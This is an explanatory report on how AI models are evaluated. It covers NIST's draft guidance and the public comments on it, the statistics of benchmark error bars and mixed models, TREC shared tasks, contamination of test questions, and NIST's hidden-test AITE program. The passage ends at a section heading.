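> The agency tested the March version of Model A on its developer's service, at medium reasoning effort, with the current eligibility manual and no internet access. The test used 100 routine questions in English, none of which had been used to choose the prompt. Model A answered 83 correctly on the first attempt (95% confidence interval: 74% to 89%) and 71 correctly in all five runs. A second model graded the answers, and caseworkers who regraded 40 answers from an earlier run disagreed with it on two.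 These results support a trial in which caseworkers check every answer. The agency did not test appeals, other languages, or how often caseworkers would notice a mistake. The developer provided free access to the model.

The interval comes from *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide written by Canada's AI safety institute and hosted by Canada's industry department (ISED). The interval gives the range of scores to expect if the evaluator repeated the test with different but similar questions. A second model that got 87 right might look better than Model A, but the guide points out that the two ranges would overlap and the lead might mean nothing. The guide also recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer, which is why the sound report ends with that disclosure.

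The poor report's figure is correct, but the test alone can't support the word "ready". An agency that read only this report might let the model answer applicants directly, without knowing that the model got 83 questions right at first but missed 12 of them in at least one later run.

The evaluator could also have made the final set larger and the tuning set smaller. With 300 questions in the final set, the margin of error would have been about 4 percentage points instead of 7 or 8, and small changes to a prompt probably don't need 296 tuning questions. The network offers its percentages only as a starting point, and notes that the number of questions in a set usually matters more than the set's share of the total.

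### Making reliability an objective

NIST invited comments on the draft but did not plan to publish them. Most of the public comments are ones that commenters posted themselves, so they may not be representative.

The researchers at Princeton University support the draft's structure but want NIST to treat reliability as an objective alongside accuracy. They tested 14 leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. Their twelve measures cover four aspects of reliability:

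- consistency, or whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task;
- robustness to changes in wording, data formats and technical conditions;
- predictability, or whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail;
- safety, which depends on how much damage its failures do.

The agents often produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. They usually handled technical faults, such as a service that took too long to respond, but a harmless rewording of the instructions could make them fail. Most couldn't distinguish tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. On τ-bench, the most common violation for every model was an incorrect charge or refund.

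Accuracy alone leaves out much of what makes an agent reliable. If two agents each complete 70 tasks out of 100, but one always fails the same 30 and the other fails a different 30 each time, a company can give the first agent's failed tasks to a person but has to check everything the second one does. Princeton University researchers found that accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only marginally. They call their findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. The study also predates the current generation of models.

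The researchers overstate the case when they describe reliability as independent of capability. A model that gets everything right is necessarily consistent, so any reliability gap due to inconsistency must close as accuracy approaches 100%. But accuracy doesn't measure how severe failures are. An agent that deletes a company's database once in a thousand tasks is a bad agent to employ despite its excellent accuracy.

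NIST's draft mentions repeated trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want to make them a basic requirement, and to have evaluators report how much results vary between runs and how severe the worst failures are. This would be expensive, because five runs cost about five times as much as one, and testing reworded prompts and simulated faults would add to the cost. NIST's approach seems good enough for a multiple-choice quiz, but the researchers have the better argument when agents can spend money or change records.

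They also suggest that evaluators state which use their claims cover, because an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work but not to work alone.

### Testing for discrimination

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil-rights and civil-society groups also commented on the draft. In NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), they argue that evaluators can follow the draft carefully and still miss the harms that matter most, because it gives no explicit guidance on civil rights when choosing what to measure.

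NFHA reached this view by trying out the draft. It tested whether several language models showed racial bias when they recommended houses to buyers, including *steering*, or directing people toward or away from neighborhoods because of their race. It used automated grading, but people who checked the raw data found invented content and faulty prompts that the automation had missed. NFHA also found that its test would stop working if the provider withdrew the grading model.

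The groups ask NIST to cover two kinds of discrimination in practice 1.1 for systems in high-stakes fields. One is *disparate treatment*, where a model, for example, answers otherwise identical requests differently for people of different races. The other is *disparate impact*, where a practice that looks neutral has worse results for one group. They also want monitoring after release, a role for legal and compliance staff, advice on what to do when a test reveals harm, and new benchmarks for fields such as housing, lending and criminal justice.

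Some of the letter's requests go beyond what AI 800-2 can do. The letter often asks NIST to "require" things, but the document is voluntary, and NIST covers monitoring in a separate report. The request about objectives would fit easily because the draft already discusses worst-case behavior, and discriminatory answers could be one example. The call for new benchmarks is also well supported by what Desai and colleagues found about the bias benchmark BBQ. An evaluator who added "check for bias" to the objective and then ran BBQ might learn little about bias in housing.

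The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes that evaluation results increasingly inform third-party credentialing, regulatory compliance and insurance underwriting. It recommends that NIST recognize readers without technical training, who are probably the most likely to rely on a headline score.

### The international version

The draft has already influenced guidance abroad. CAISI founded an international network on AI measurement and evaluation in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. CAISI hosted them in San Diego in December 2025, and the network published eight points of agreement in February 2026. NIST says these points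 reflect many of the center's efforts, including the draft.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) coordinates the network this year. Its *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* recommends, among other things, that evaluators state their objective before they start, describe each evaluation separately and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. The network's members could not agree on how flexible a standard template for reports should be.

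The fuller guide followed in July. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide as building on AI 800-2. The guide follows the first two stages of NIST's draft almost step by step and repeatedly refers readers to that draft for details. It also adopts comparability, real-world relevance and cost control as its design principles. NIST's fourth principle, optimizing performance, becomes a section on elicitation, where the network adds the most detail of its own. CAISSI and AISI wrote a joint paper on analyzing transcripts, which the guide recommends.

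The July guide's biggest omission is NIST's third stage. The network leaves the interpretation of results out of scope, and its advice to report uncertainty appears, oddly, in a list of common bugs. Canada's guide covers much of what is missing and links to a report template from CAISSI. The July guide also leaves out how to build a benchmark, study uplift and test safeguards by attacking them. It has no specific advice on testing in different languages and cultures, although that was one of the eight points in February.

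The ten governments started largely from an American draft, and CAISSI took part in the discussions, so the agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence for their advice than independent agreement would be. The governments' endorsement does suggest that evaluators in several countries find the advice usable, and shared practices would make results easier to compare. But the guide also refers readers to a draft that NIST could still change.

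For agents, the network refers evaluators to NIST's draft, the Princeton research and other work. AISI says the network's members will pay particular attention to agents in their next round of guidance.

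## How uncertain is a benchmark score?

The benefits agency's evaluator reported a score of 83%, with a confidence interval of 74% to 89%. That interval is too wide for a reader who cares only about the test's 100 questions, because it includes uncertainty from which questions the agency chose to write.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on a fixed benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the benchmark. The plain average of the results is a reasonable estimate of both, but each needs a different error bar.

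Most people who read a score want generalized accuracy, whether or not they know the term. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives one exception, a driving theory test whose questions are public and where the aim is to learn those particular questions.

### Two standard errors for one average

A *standard error* is roughly how far an estimate typically falls from the quantity it estimates. A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate.

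Suppose an evaluator asks a model *n* questions and lets it attempt each one *K* times. The model has some probability *p<sub>i</sub>* of answering question *i* correctly on any attempt. Two more quantities determine the standard error:

- *W*, the variance within questions, is the average of *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*). It is zero if the model always gives the same result on the same question, and largest if every answer is a coin flip.
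- *B*, the variance between questions, is the variance of *p<sub>i</sub>* from one question to another. It is large if the model finds some questions much harder than others.

If the questions are fixed, the only source of chance is the model's inconsistency:

$$SE_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{W}{nK}}$$

If the questions are a random sample from a large population, a different sample might have been easier or harder, so *B* matters too:

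$$SE_{\text{generalized}} = \sqrt{\frac{B + W/K}{n}}$$

The first formula follows from Wang's appendix. The second comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide from the AI company Anthropic. Both require independent attempts, and the second also requires independent questions.

For example, a model might attempt each of 200 questions five times. On each attempt, it has a 95% chance of answering correctly for half of the questions and a 45% chance for the other half, so its mean is 70%. *W* is the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.45 × 0.55, which is 0.1475. Every *p<sub>i</sub>* is 0.25 away from the mean, so *B* is 0.25², or 0.0625. The standard error is √(0.1475/1000) = 0.012 for benchmark accuracy and √((0.0625 + 0.1475/5)/200) = 0.021 for generalized accuracy.

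With one attempt per question, evaluators usually multiply the mean score by one minus itself, divide by *n* and take the square root, which gives √(0.70 × 0.30/200) = 0.032. This is the generalized formula with *K* = 1, since *B* and *W* add up to 0.21.

| Test of the same model | Standard error | 95% interval around 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Five attempts, benchmark accuracy | 1.2 points | 67.6% to 72.4% |
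| Five attempts, generalized accuracy | 2.1 points | 65.8% to 74.2% |
| One attempt, usual formula | 3.2 points | 63.6% to 76.4% |

Treating the 1,000 answers as if they came from 1,000 different questions gives a standard error of 1.4 points, which is too large for benchmark accuracy and too small for generalized accuracy.

Enough attempts can make the benchmark error arbitrarily small, but they can't bring the generalized error below √(*B*/*n*), which is 1.8 points here. With ten attempts it would be 2.0 points, hardly better than with five. Miller advises raising *K* until *W*/*K* is much smaller than *B*. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a way to apply this rule by running 100 randomly chosen questions ten times each and estimating both variances from the results.

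Lowering the model's temperature to make its answers more consistent is a bad substitute. A model that answers a true-or-false question correctly 40% of the time at its normal setting may get it wrong every time at temperature zero. In one of Miller's examples, lowering the temperature to zero removes *W* but triples *B*.

In a real test, nobody knows the *p<sub>i</sub>*. For generalized accuracy, the evaluator can average the attempts at each question, take the standard deviation of those averages and divide by √*n*. For benchmark accuracy, the evaluator needs at least two attempts per question to measure how much the results vary on each one. Wang warns against running the whole benchmark five times and estimating the uncertainty from the spread of the five totals. In a simulation with 100 questions, the variance of that estimate was about 500 times that of an estimate based on the results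 for each question.

### When a lead holds only on the test

Suppose the model in the example is Model A, and Model B answers the same 200 questions, also with five attempts at each. The questions come in four groups of 50:

| Group | Model A's chance of a right answer | Model B's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% |
| 2 | 95% | 40% |
| 3 | 45% | 90% |
| 4 | 45% | 40% |
| Mean | 70% | 65% |

On these questions Model A is clearly better. Its lead is 5 points with a standard error of 1.8, so the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 8.5 points. But much of Model A's score comes from group 2 and much of Model B's comes from group 3, and another sample might contain more questions from group 3. For generalized accuracy, the standard error of the lead is 3.1 points and the interval runs from −1 to 11. Someone choosing a model for similar questions can't be confident that A is better.

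Now suppose Model B instead has a 90% chance of answering correctly wherever A has 95%, and a 40% chance wherever A has 45%. The two totals don't change, but A is now 5 points better on every question. A different sample of questions would hardly affect the lead, and the lead's standard error is 1.8 points in both senses.

Evaluators can tell these cases apart with a *paired* comparison, in which they subtract one model's result from the other's on each question before calculating the error. If they had only the two scores and their generalized errors, they would calculate an error of 3.1 points in both cases. Overlapping intervals are therefore a poor reason to dismiss a lead when both models were tested on the same questions.

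Real models can resemble either case. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two models whose totals on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, differ by seven answers out of 5,761. One is better at putting adjectives in order and the other at logical deduction. Wang, however, found that models with similar totals mostly succeed on the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired test can detect a difference between two typical models only when it is at least about 11 points. Pairing the results by question and repeating the attempts reduces this to 2 to 4 points.

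Comparing many models also increases the chance of finding false differences. Twenty-two models make 231 pairs, so if all the models were equally good, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would find about 12 differences. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) uses paired tests to compare six small models that answered the same 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs seemed to differ, but only three did after correction for the number of comparisons.

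### How a mixed model works

NIST's main proposal is for evaluators to use *generalized linear mixed models* (GLMMs), which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. The simplest kind predicts the chance of a correct answer from the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty.

Subtracting difficulty from ability gives a number that could be anything, whereas a probability has to be between 0 and 1. The *logistic link* converts one to the other by way of odds. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, and the logarithm of the odds can take any value. The model sets that logarithm equal to ability minus difficulty:

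$$\ln\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \theta_m - b_i$$

Here *p<sub>mi</sub>* is the probability that model *m* answers question *i* correctly, *θ<sub>m</sub>* is the model's ability, *b<sub>i</sub>* is the question's difficulty and ln is the natural logarithm. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The equation is the Rasch model, which dates from 1960 and belongs to *item response theory*, a set of methods for analyzing tests of people.

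In the earlier example, an ability of 1.37 and difficulties of −1.57 and 1.57 reproduce the chances of 95% on the easy questions and 45% on the hard ones. A model with an ability of 0.37 would have chances of 87% and 23%. The same drop in ability lowers the chance of a correct answer by 8 percentage points on the easy questions and 22 on the hard ones, because models' scores have little room to differ near the top of the scale.

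A mixed model treats the questions' difficulties as draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. This also describes questions outside the benchmark, which estimating each difficulty separately wouldn't do. Quantities treated as draws in this way are called *random effects*. The abilities of the particular AI models being compared can be *fixed effects*, and the statistical model is called "mixed" because it has both kinds.

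To estimate generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages the model's chance of a right answer over the whole curve. Using its chance on a question of average difficulty instead would give the wrong result. The example model would get such a question right 80% of the time, but its average over the curve is 70%.

The curve also moderates extreme estimates. If every AI model fails a question on every attempt, the estimated difficulty from those results alone would be infinite. A mixed model gives a high but finite estimate because it takes account of how hard the other questions are. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *HiBayES*, a software framework from Britain's AI Security Institute, for expensive tests of agents that yield fewer than 20 results each. They acknowledge that mixed models take much more checking than a simple average,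 since the fitting can fail and the evaluator has to choose suitable assumptions.

Fitting a mixed model requires the result for each question, which most evaluators don't publish. This is one more reason for the data releases that *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* calls for.

### NIST's study of 22 models

NIST tried the method on simulated data and on the 22 models' results from three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, which has questions in many languages.

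On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods gave similar accuracy estimates but different intervals. For benchmark accuracy, the usual formula gave much wider intervals than the one for fixed questions. For generalized accuracy, the usual formula was valid, but using repeated attempts narrowed the intervals, and the mixed model narrowed them further. NIST notes that the mixed model's additional narrowing depends on extra assumptions. Evaluators who only want a sound error bar can use repeated attempts and the simpler formulas. The case for a mixed model is stronger when they also want to learn about the questions.

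The difficulty estimates, for example, show that chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' labels were a weak guide to difficulty. The median difficulty was almost the same for questions labeled hard undergraduate, hard graduate and expert level, so selecting only the "expert" questions would not produce a harder test for models. Difficulty varied most among the undergraduate questions and least among the expert ones.

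NIST also used the mixed model to separate the variance between questions from the variance between attempts at the same question. Two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard illustrate the difference. In "Formal Fallacies", models judge whether an argument is logically valid, and in "Penguins in a Table" they answer questions about a small table of data. A set of models averaged about 83% on each. The models' accuracy varied more from question to question on the penguin task, while on the fallacies task they were more likely to get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

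This affects how an evaluator should divide a budget between repeated attempts and new questions. Repeated attempts reduce only the variance within questions, so they would reduce the uncertainty of the score more on the fallacies task, while new questions are more important for the penguin task.

### Questions are rarely a random sample

Generalized accuracy depends on a population of questions that usually exists only in theory, which Miller describes as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". For GPQA-Diamond, the population is something like the questions that the same writers might have produced and the same editors might have kept, because nobody drew the benchmark's questions at random from a list of all science questions. A chemistry laboratory's questions could be quite different.

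No standard error covers that difference. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, some of which supply far more tasks than others. When Qiu gave every eligible project an equal chance of selection, scores came out 3 to 4 points too low on average. Adding more tasks chosen in the same way would not remove this kind of bias.

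The formulas also leave out the evaluator's choices, such as the prompt and the grader. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If so, the true standard errors are about 1.7 to 2.5 times the published ones. It is safer to treat the generalized error as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

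### Questions that depend on one another

Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, or include several versions of one problem. If a model misunderstands the passage, it may get all of those questions wrong, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller looked at DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

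Qiu measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which turns grade-school math problems into templates and fills each one with different names and numbers. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a small math model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. When the 100 problems came from only 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and an ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

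An evaluator can correct for this by multiplying the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (*V* − 1)*ρ*), where *V* is the number of questions from each source and *ρ* is the correlation between results on questions from the same source. In Qiu's case *V* was 10 and *ρ* about 0.74, so the factor was 2.8. The correction raised the standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the 9.2 that Qiu observed.

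A mixed model can include a random effect for each passage or template. But if a benchmark has very few sources, its own results aren't enough to estimate how much other sources would differ. Qiu therefore recommends estimating the correlation from earlier results. On SWE-bench Verified, the public results of ten systems were enough to predict how much a typical new system's score would vary, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. When a benchmark doesn't label its sources, Llewellyn and Gray suggest grouping prompts by text similarity (*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*).

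### One ability may not be enough

The simple mixed model assumes that a model with more ability is more likely to answer any given question correctly. Luo and colleagues tested this kind of assumption on 1,348 models' answers to BIG-Bench Hard, one of NIST's three benchmarks, and found that it often fails. In a task about following directions, for example, some models did better on the questions whose correct answer was "Yes" and others on those whose correct answer was "No".

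Some models' scores partly reflect a tendency to do better on questions with certain correct answers. Luo and colleagues estimated this tendency for each model and removed it from the scores. Two models that had been only 14 right answers apart moved hundreds of places in opposite directions. The adjusted ranking isn't obviously better, since questions with different answers may also differ in content. But an evaluator who fitted only model ability and question difficulty wouldn't notice the problem.

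More elaborate statistical models can allow for such patterns, but they make "ability" harder to interpret. They often add a *discrimination* value for each question, which describes how sharply the question separates strong AI models from weak ones. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* points out that two AI models with equal accuracy can then get different ability estimates because they missed different questions. A buyer who saw only the ability estimates might think that one model had answered more questions correctly.

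Researchers disagree about how well these methods work for AI. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that 1–3% of the questions were enough to predict 192 models' performance on the full set of questions from eight safety benchmarks. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, also used an item response model to build smaller benchmarks, which agreed better with human preferences. But Wang cites two studies in which item response theory did not work well, and argues that models' answers are often too inconsistent to support conclusions about individual questions from a few results.

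The number of models also matters. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 combinations of benchmark, models and estimation method. Some methods became impractical on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and estimates of question difficulty if there were few models or their abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Twenty-two models would be a small sample in human testing, so NIST's finding about chemistry questions as a whole is probably more reliable than its estimate for any single question.

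### Small tests and near-perfect scores

The usual formula fails when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. If a model gets 10 out of 10, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though ten questions cannot prove that the model never makes mistakes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that error bars of this type are usually much too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. It recommends Bayesian and other methods suited to small samples.

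Mixed models also work less well when scores are high. If every model answers a question correctly on every attempt, we can tell that the question is easy for them, but not how easy. Small differences in accuracy also become large differences in ability near the top of the scale. If all the questions were equally hard, going from 95% to 99% would take as much extra ability as going from 50% to 84%. On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, the difference between 95% and 99% is about eight answers, and a few errors in the answer key could account for much of it.

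GPQA-Diamond scores have saturated since NIST's study, and Vals AI's public leaderboard, *GPQA Diamond*, no longer runs the benchmark on new models for that reason. As of September 1, 2026, its top three models scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. The usual standard error for such a score is about 1.5 points, twice the gap between first and third place. Pairing and repeated attempts might still separate the three models on these questions, but an evaluator would need harder questions to find out which is best at science.

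## How do blind tests shared by many laboratories work?

Harder questions stop being useful if developers train on them, so it matters who sees a test and when. NIST has long dealt with this through *shared tasks*. An organizer sets one task and gives every laboratory the same data but withholds the answers. The laboratories run their systems and submit the output, the organizer scores it all the same way, and everyone meets to discuss what worked. This also provides the regular comparisons that most AI evaluation lacks.

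### The Text REtrieval Conference

NIST has tested search systems through the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) since 1992. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST’s Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) describes how TREC began. By 1990 academic researchers had promising statistical methods for search, but companies were reluctant to adopt them because nobody had shown publicly that they worked at scale. The largest test collection in common use had about 12,000 documents. DARPA, the Pentagon's research funder, then paid for a NIST researcher, Donna Harman, to build one with about 750,000. She persuaded DARPA to let everyone use it, and about 25 organizations took part in the first round.

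In the yearly cycle that Rowe and colleagues describe, NIST releases the documents around March and the questions, or *topics*, in late spring. Participants usually have six to eight weeks to return their results, which leaves little time to adapt a system to the topics. Voorhees explains in *Using Challenge Problems to Drive Technology* that a system returns a ranked list of its best 1,000 documents for each topic. Assessors, many of them former intelligence analysts, decide which documents are relevant without knowing which system found them. Participants get their scores in the autumn and meet in November to compare methods, including the ones that failed.

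The tasks change as the field does. TREC started with ordinary text search and later added video, genomics and legal documents. The more recent TREC RAG Track tests systems that search a collection and then write an answer citing the passages they used. *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference (TREC 2025)* (Soboroff and Awad, 2026) covers the round that ended in December 2025. Every current task must reapply for the next cycle, according to NIST's *Call for Track Proposals for TREC 2027*.

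### Judging half a million documents

Search researchers mainly care about two quantities. *Precision* is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and *recall* is the share of all relevant documents that the system retrieved. If a collection has 40 relevant documents and a system returns 50 documents, 20 of them relevant, its precision is 40% and its recall is 50%. Anyone can check precision by reading the 50 documents, but checking recall also requires knowing about the 20 relevant documents that the system missed, which could be anywhere in the collection.

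The 1999 collection had about 525,000 documents and 50 topics, so judging every document for every topic would have taken more than 26 million decisions. NIST used *pooling* instead. For each topic, it took the top 100 documents from each of 71 submissions, removed the duplicates and gave the rest to an assessor. Systems often find the same documents, so each pool had between 1,046 and 2,992 documents, out of a possible 7,100. The assessors made 86,830 judgments, about 0.3% of the number needed to judge every document for every topic. NIST counted every unjudged document as irrelevant.

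Pooling works if the submissions are varied enough to find nearly all the relevant documents. Otherwise, a later system could get no credit for finding relevant documents that the earlier ones missed. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, tested for this problem in the 1999 collection. They added five new sets of search results, three of them from modern neural networks, and pooled these with 52 of the original submissions that NIST had left out of the first pools. Assessors judged 3,842 more documents and found only 158 relevant. The rankings of all 134 systems before and after the new judgments were almost identical, with a correlation above 0.99.

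That collection was unusually well made, partly because people guided some of the original searches by hand and found documents that automatic systems missed. Smaller pools are riskier. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) cites research in which pools too small for their collections favored systems that look for the words in a topic's title. Newer TREC collections with shallower pools can also seriously disadvantage a system that retrieves relevant but unjudged documents, according to *TREC Deep Learning Track* (2021).

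### What was TREC worth?

Voorhees reports that search effectiveness doubled in TREC's first six years. Her chart compares successive versions of one search system, SMART, on the same sets of questions, so easier questions can't explain the improvement. But the chart doesn't show how much search would have improved without TREC. NIST hired RTI International, a research institute, to estimate TREC's economic value.

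Rowe and colleagues, who did the study, first considered asking researchers what they would have spent if TREC hadn't existed. Researchers found this too hard to answer, so the team used *contingent valuation*, a survey method for estimating how much people value something that has no market price. They gave each respondent an amount and asked whether TREC had contributed at least that much value to their organization's research, then raised or lowered the amount until the answer changed. The first amount was half the cost of the organization's search researchers plus a fee for data, multiplied by the number of years the organization had used TREC. A company with ten such researchers and five years of use would have started at about $4.7 million.

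Of the 404 survey respondents, 93 were in the United States, including 28 at companies and 61 at universities. Using a discount rate of 7% a year, RTI estimated that TREC cost $15.9 million from 1991 to 2009. It estimated the benefits, discounted at the same rate, at $53.3 million for the organizations in the survey and $80.7 million when extrapolated to others. The benefit-cost ratios were therefore 3.35 and 5.07.

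Both ratios depend on how much TREC's users said it was worth to them. RTI recruited these users through TREC's mailing list and another for search researchers, so people who had found TREC useless were probably less likely to respond. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that the first amount can influence the final answer. They also left out the cost of participants' time, partly because these researchers would have been doing research anyway. On the other hand, the ratios exclude any benefit to the public from better search engines. The study is good evidence that researchers valued TREC, but weak evidence that each dollar spent on it returned three to five dollars.

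Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told RTI that TREC had less influence on web search from the early 2000s, when its collections failed to keep up in size with those that search companies used.

### How test questions get into training data

TREC makes its topics and judgments public after each round, and researchers can keep using them for years. Publishing test material is riskier with language models because they may be trained on it, a problem called contamination. Much of their training text comes from the public web, where a question and its answer may appear on the benchmark's download page or in a paper or forum post that quotes them. Developers can filter out exact copies, but translations and paraphrases are harder to catch. Questions can also leak during a test if the evaluator sends them to a company's online service and the company trains on what users send.

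Anyone with access to the training data can search it for long runs of words from the test. Outsiders usually have to look for evidence in the model's behavior. They can give the model the first half of a question and see whether it produces the rest word for word, or write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. Neither method is conclusive, since a model may have learned from a question without being able to recite it, and the new questions may be harder.

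To check scores on the math benchmark GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested models on about 1,200 new problems of similar difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports that accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops. But many models, including most of the leading ones at the time, showed little sign that familiarity with GSM8K had raised their scores.

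*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) looked for memorization in programming tests. It gave models a description of a software bug, without the software itself, and asked which file contained the fault. Models named the right file up to 76% of the time for projects in the SWE-bench benchmark, but at most 53% of the time for other projects. Some of this difference may come from general familiarity with well-known software rather than from having seen the test, but it still means that part of a score on such a benchmark may reflect memory.

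### Tests that developers never see

An evaluator can avoid most of these leaks by never releasing the test. In NIST's face recognition tests, which began in 2000 and now run continuously, developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on photographs the developers never see. This also lets NIST use images it couldn't publish for privacy reasons, such as visa photographs and police mugshots. In 2019 it compared 189 algorithms from 99 developers and found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for some demographic groups as for others. NIST has used the same arrangement to test software that detects activities in video, such as a person opening a car trunk, according to its evaluation plan (NIST, 2019).

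In July 2026 NIST started a similar program for AI models, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which ITL runs. AITE's first three tests measure how well models perform ordinary technical tasks, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes the program as focused on safety.

AITE has two kinds of participant, according to a NIST road map (2026). Data providers contribute a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, and learn how well top models do that task. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others. NIST accepts any model that works with its software interface and meets its evaluation criteria, and tests models in the order they arrive. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a government category for material that is sensitive but not secret. The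 test data stay hidden, but NIST publishes a specification for each test and a leaderboard with scores and margins of error.

The first test is about quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons and may be useful in quantum computers. Tuning them takes expert judgment, which makes large systems impractical. The model receives part of a diagram of a device's electrical response and estimates the probabilities that it shows no dot, one dot or two. A program labeled the diagrams using established physics, and four experts checked the labels, according to the specification from NIST (2026). The score is the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and those in the labels.

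In the genomics test, the model receives an image of DNA sequencing data and a list of variants, or differences from a reference genome, that the data supposedly contain. It must decide whether the whole list is correct. NIST's specification (2026) defines the score as the average of two error rates, for accepting incorrect lists and rejecting correct ones. NIST deliberately chose difficult regions of the genome.

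In the public safety test, the model receives three frames from a scripted video, usually filmed from a distance, and must decide whether they show evidence of a public safety event. The score combines the rates of missed events and false alarms.

NIST's *AITE Test Results* lists only "Example Model 1", an open-source model released in autumn 2025. Lower scores are better on all three tests. The last column of the table shows the score a system would get if it ignored the images, derived from NIST's scoring formulas.

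| Test | Trials | Example model's score (95% interval) | Score without looking at the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | At most 0.22, by giving each answer a probability of one third |
| Genome variants | 10,000 | 0.5606 (0.5492 to 0.5721) | 0.5, by always giving the same answer |
| Public safety events | 3,000 | 0.0688 (0.0309 to 0.104) | 0.01 or 1, by always answering "no" |

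On the first two tests, the model did worse than a system that learned nothing from the images. Reversing all its genomics answers would have lowered its error rate to 0.44. A result reliably worse than chance can come from a confusing prompt or a fault in the scoring, so both are worth checking for before attributing the result to the model.

The public safety score could be very good or very bad. The specification from NIST (2026) makes a false alarm 20 times as costly as a miss and assumes that events occur 1% of the time. On this raw scale, always answering "no" costs 0.01. NIST then divides by that amount to get a normalized cost:

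$$C_{\text{norm}} = P_{\text{miss}} + 1980 \times P_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Here the two *P* terms are the rates of misses and false alarms. The results page doesn't indicate which scale it uses. If 0.0688 is the raw cost, the model did about seven times worse than a system that never raises an alarm. If it is the normalized cost, the model missed about 7% of events and raised no false alarms, because a single false alarm in 3,000 trials would have added at least 0.66 to the cost.

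The weights are also surprising, since an emergency service would normally worry more about missing a fire than about checking a quiet street. NIST may have reversed them by mistake. If they are correct, the test is too small. Under these weights, a model that raised a false alarm for one quiet scene in 2,000 would be about as bad as one that never raised an alarm, but it would have at least a one-in-five chance of completing 3,000 trials without a false alarm.

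These are early results, and NIST is still testing the program's procedures. AITE is in the first of four planned phases, in which NIST will accept a very limited number of tests and models while it learns to work with outside groups. NIST plans to add more varied tasks in phase two, expand to a large number of tests and models in phase three, and in phase four keep expanding as needs change. It hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually. It has set no dates for the later phases because their timing depends on its capacity and how many people take part.

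### What hidden tests cost

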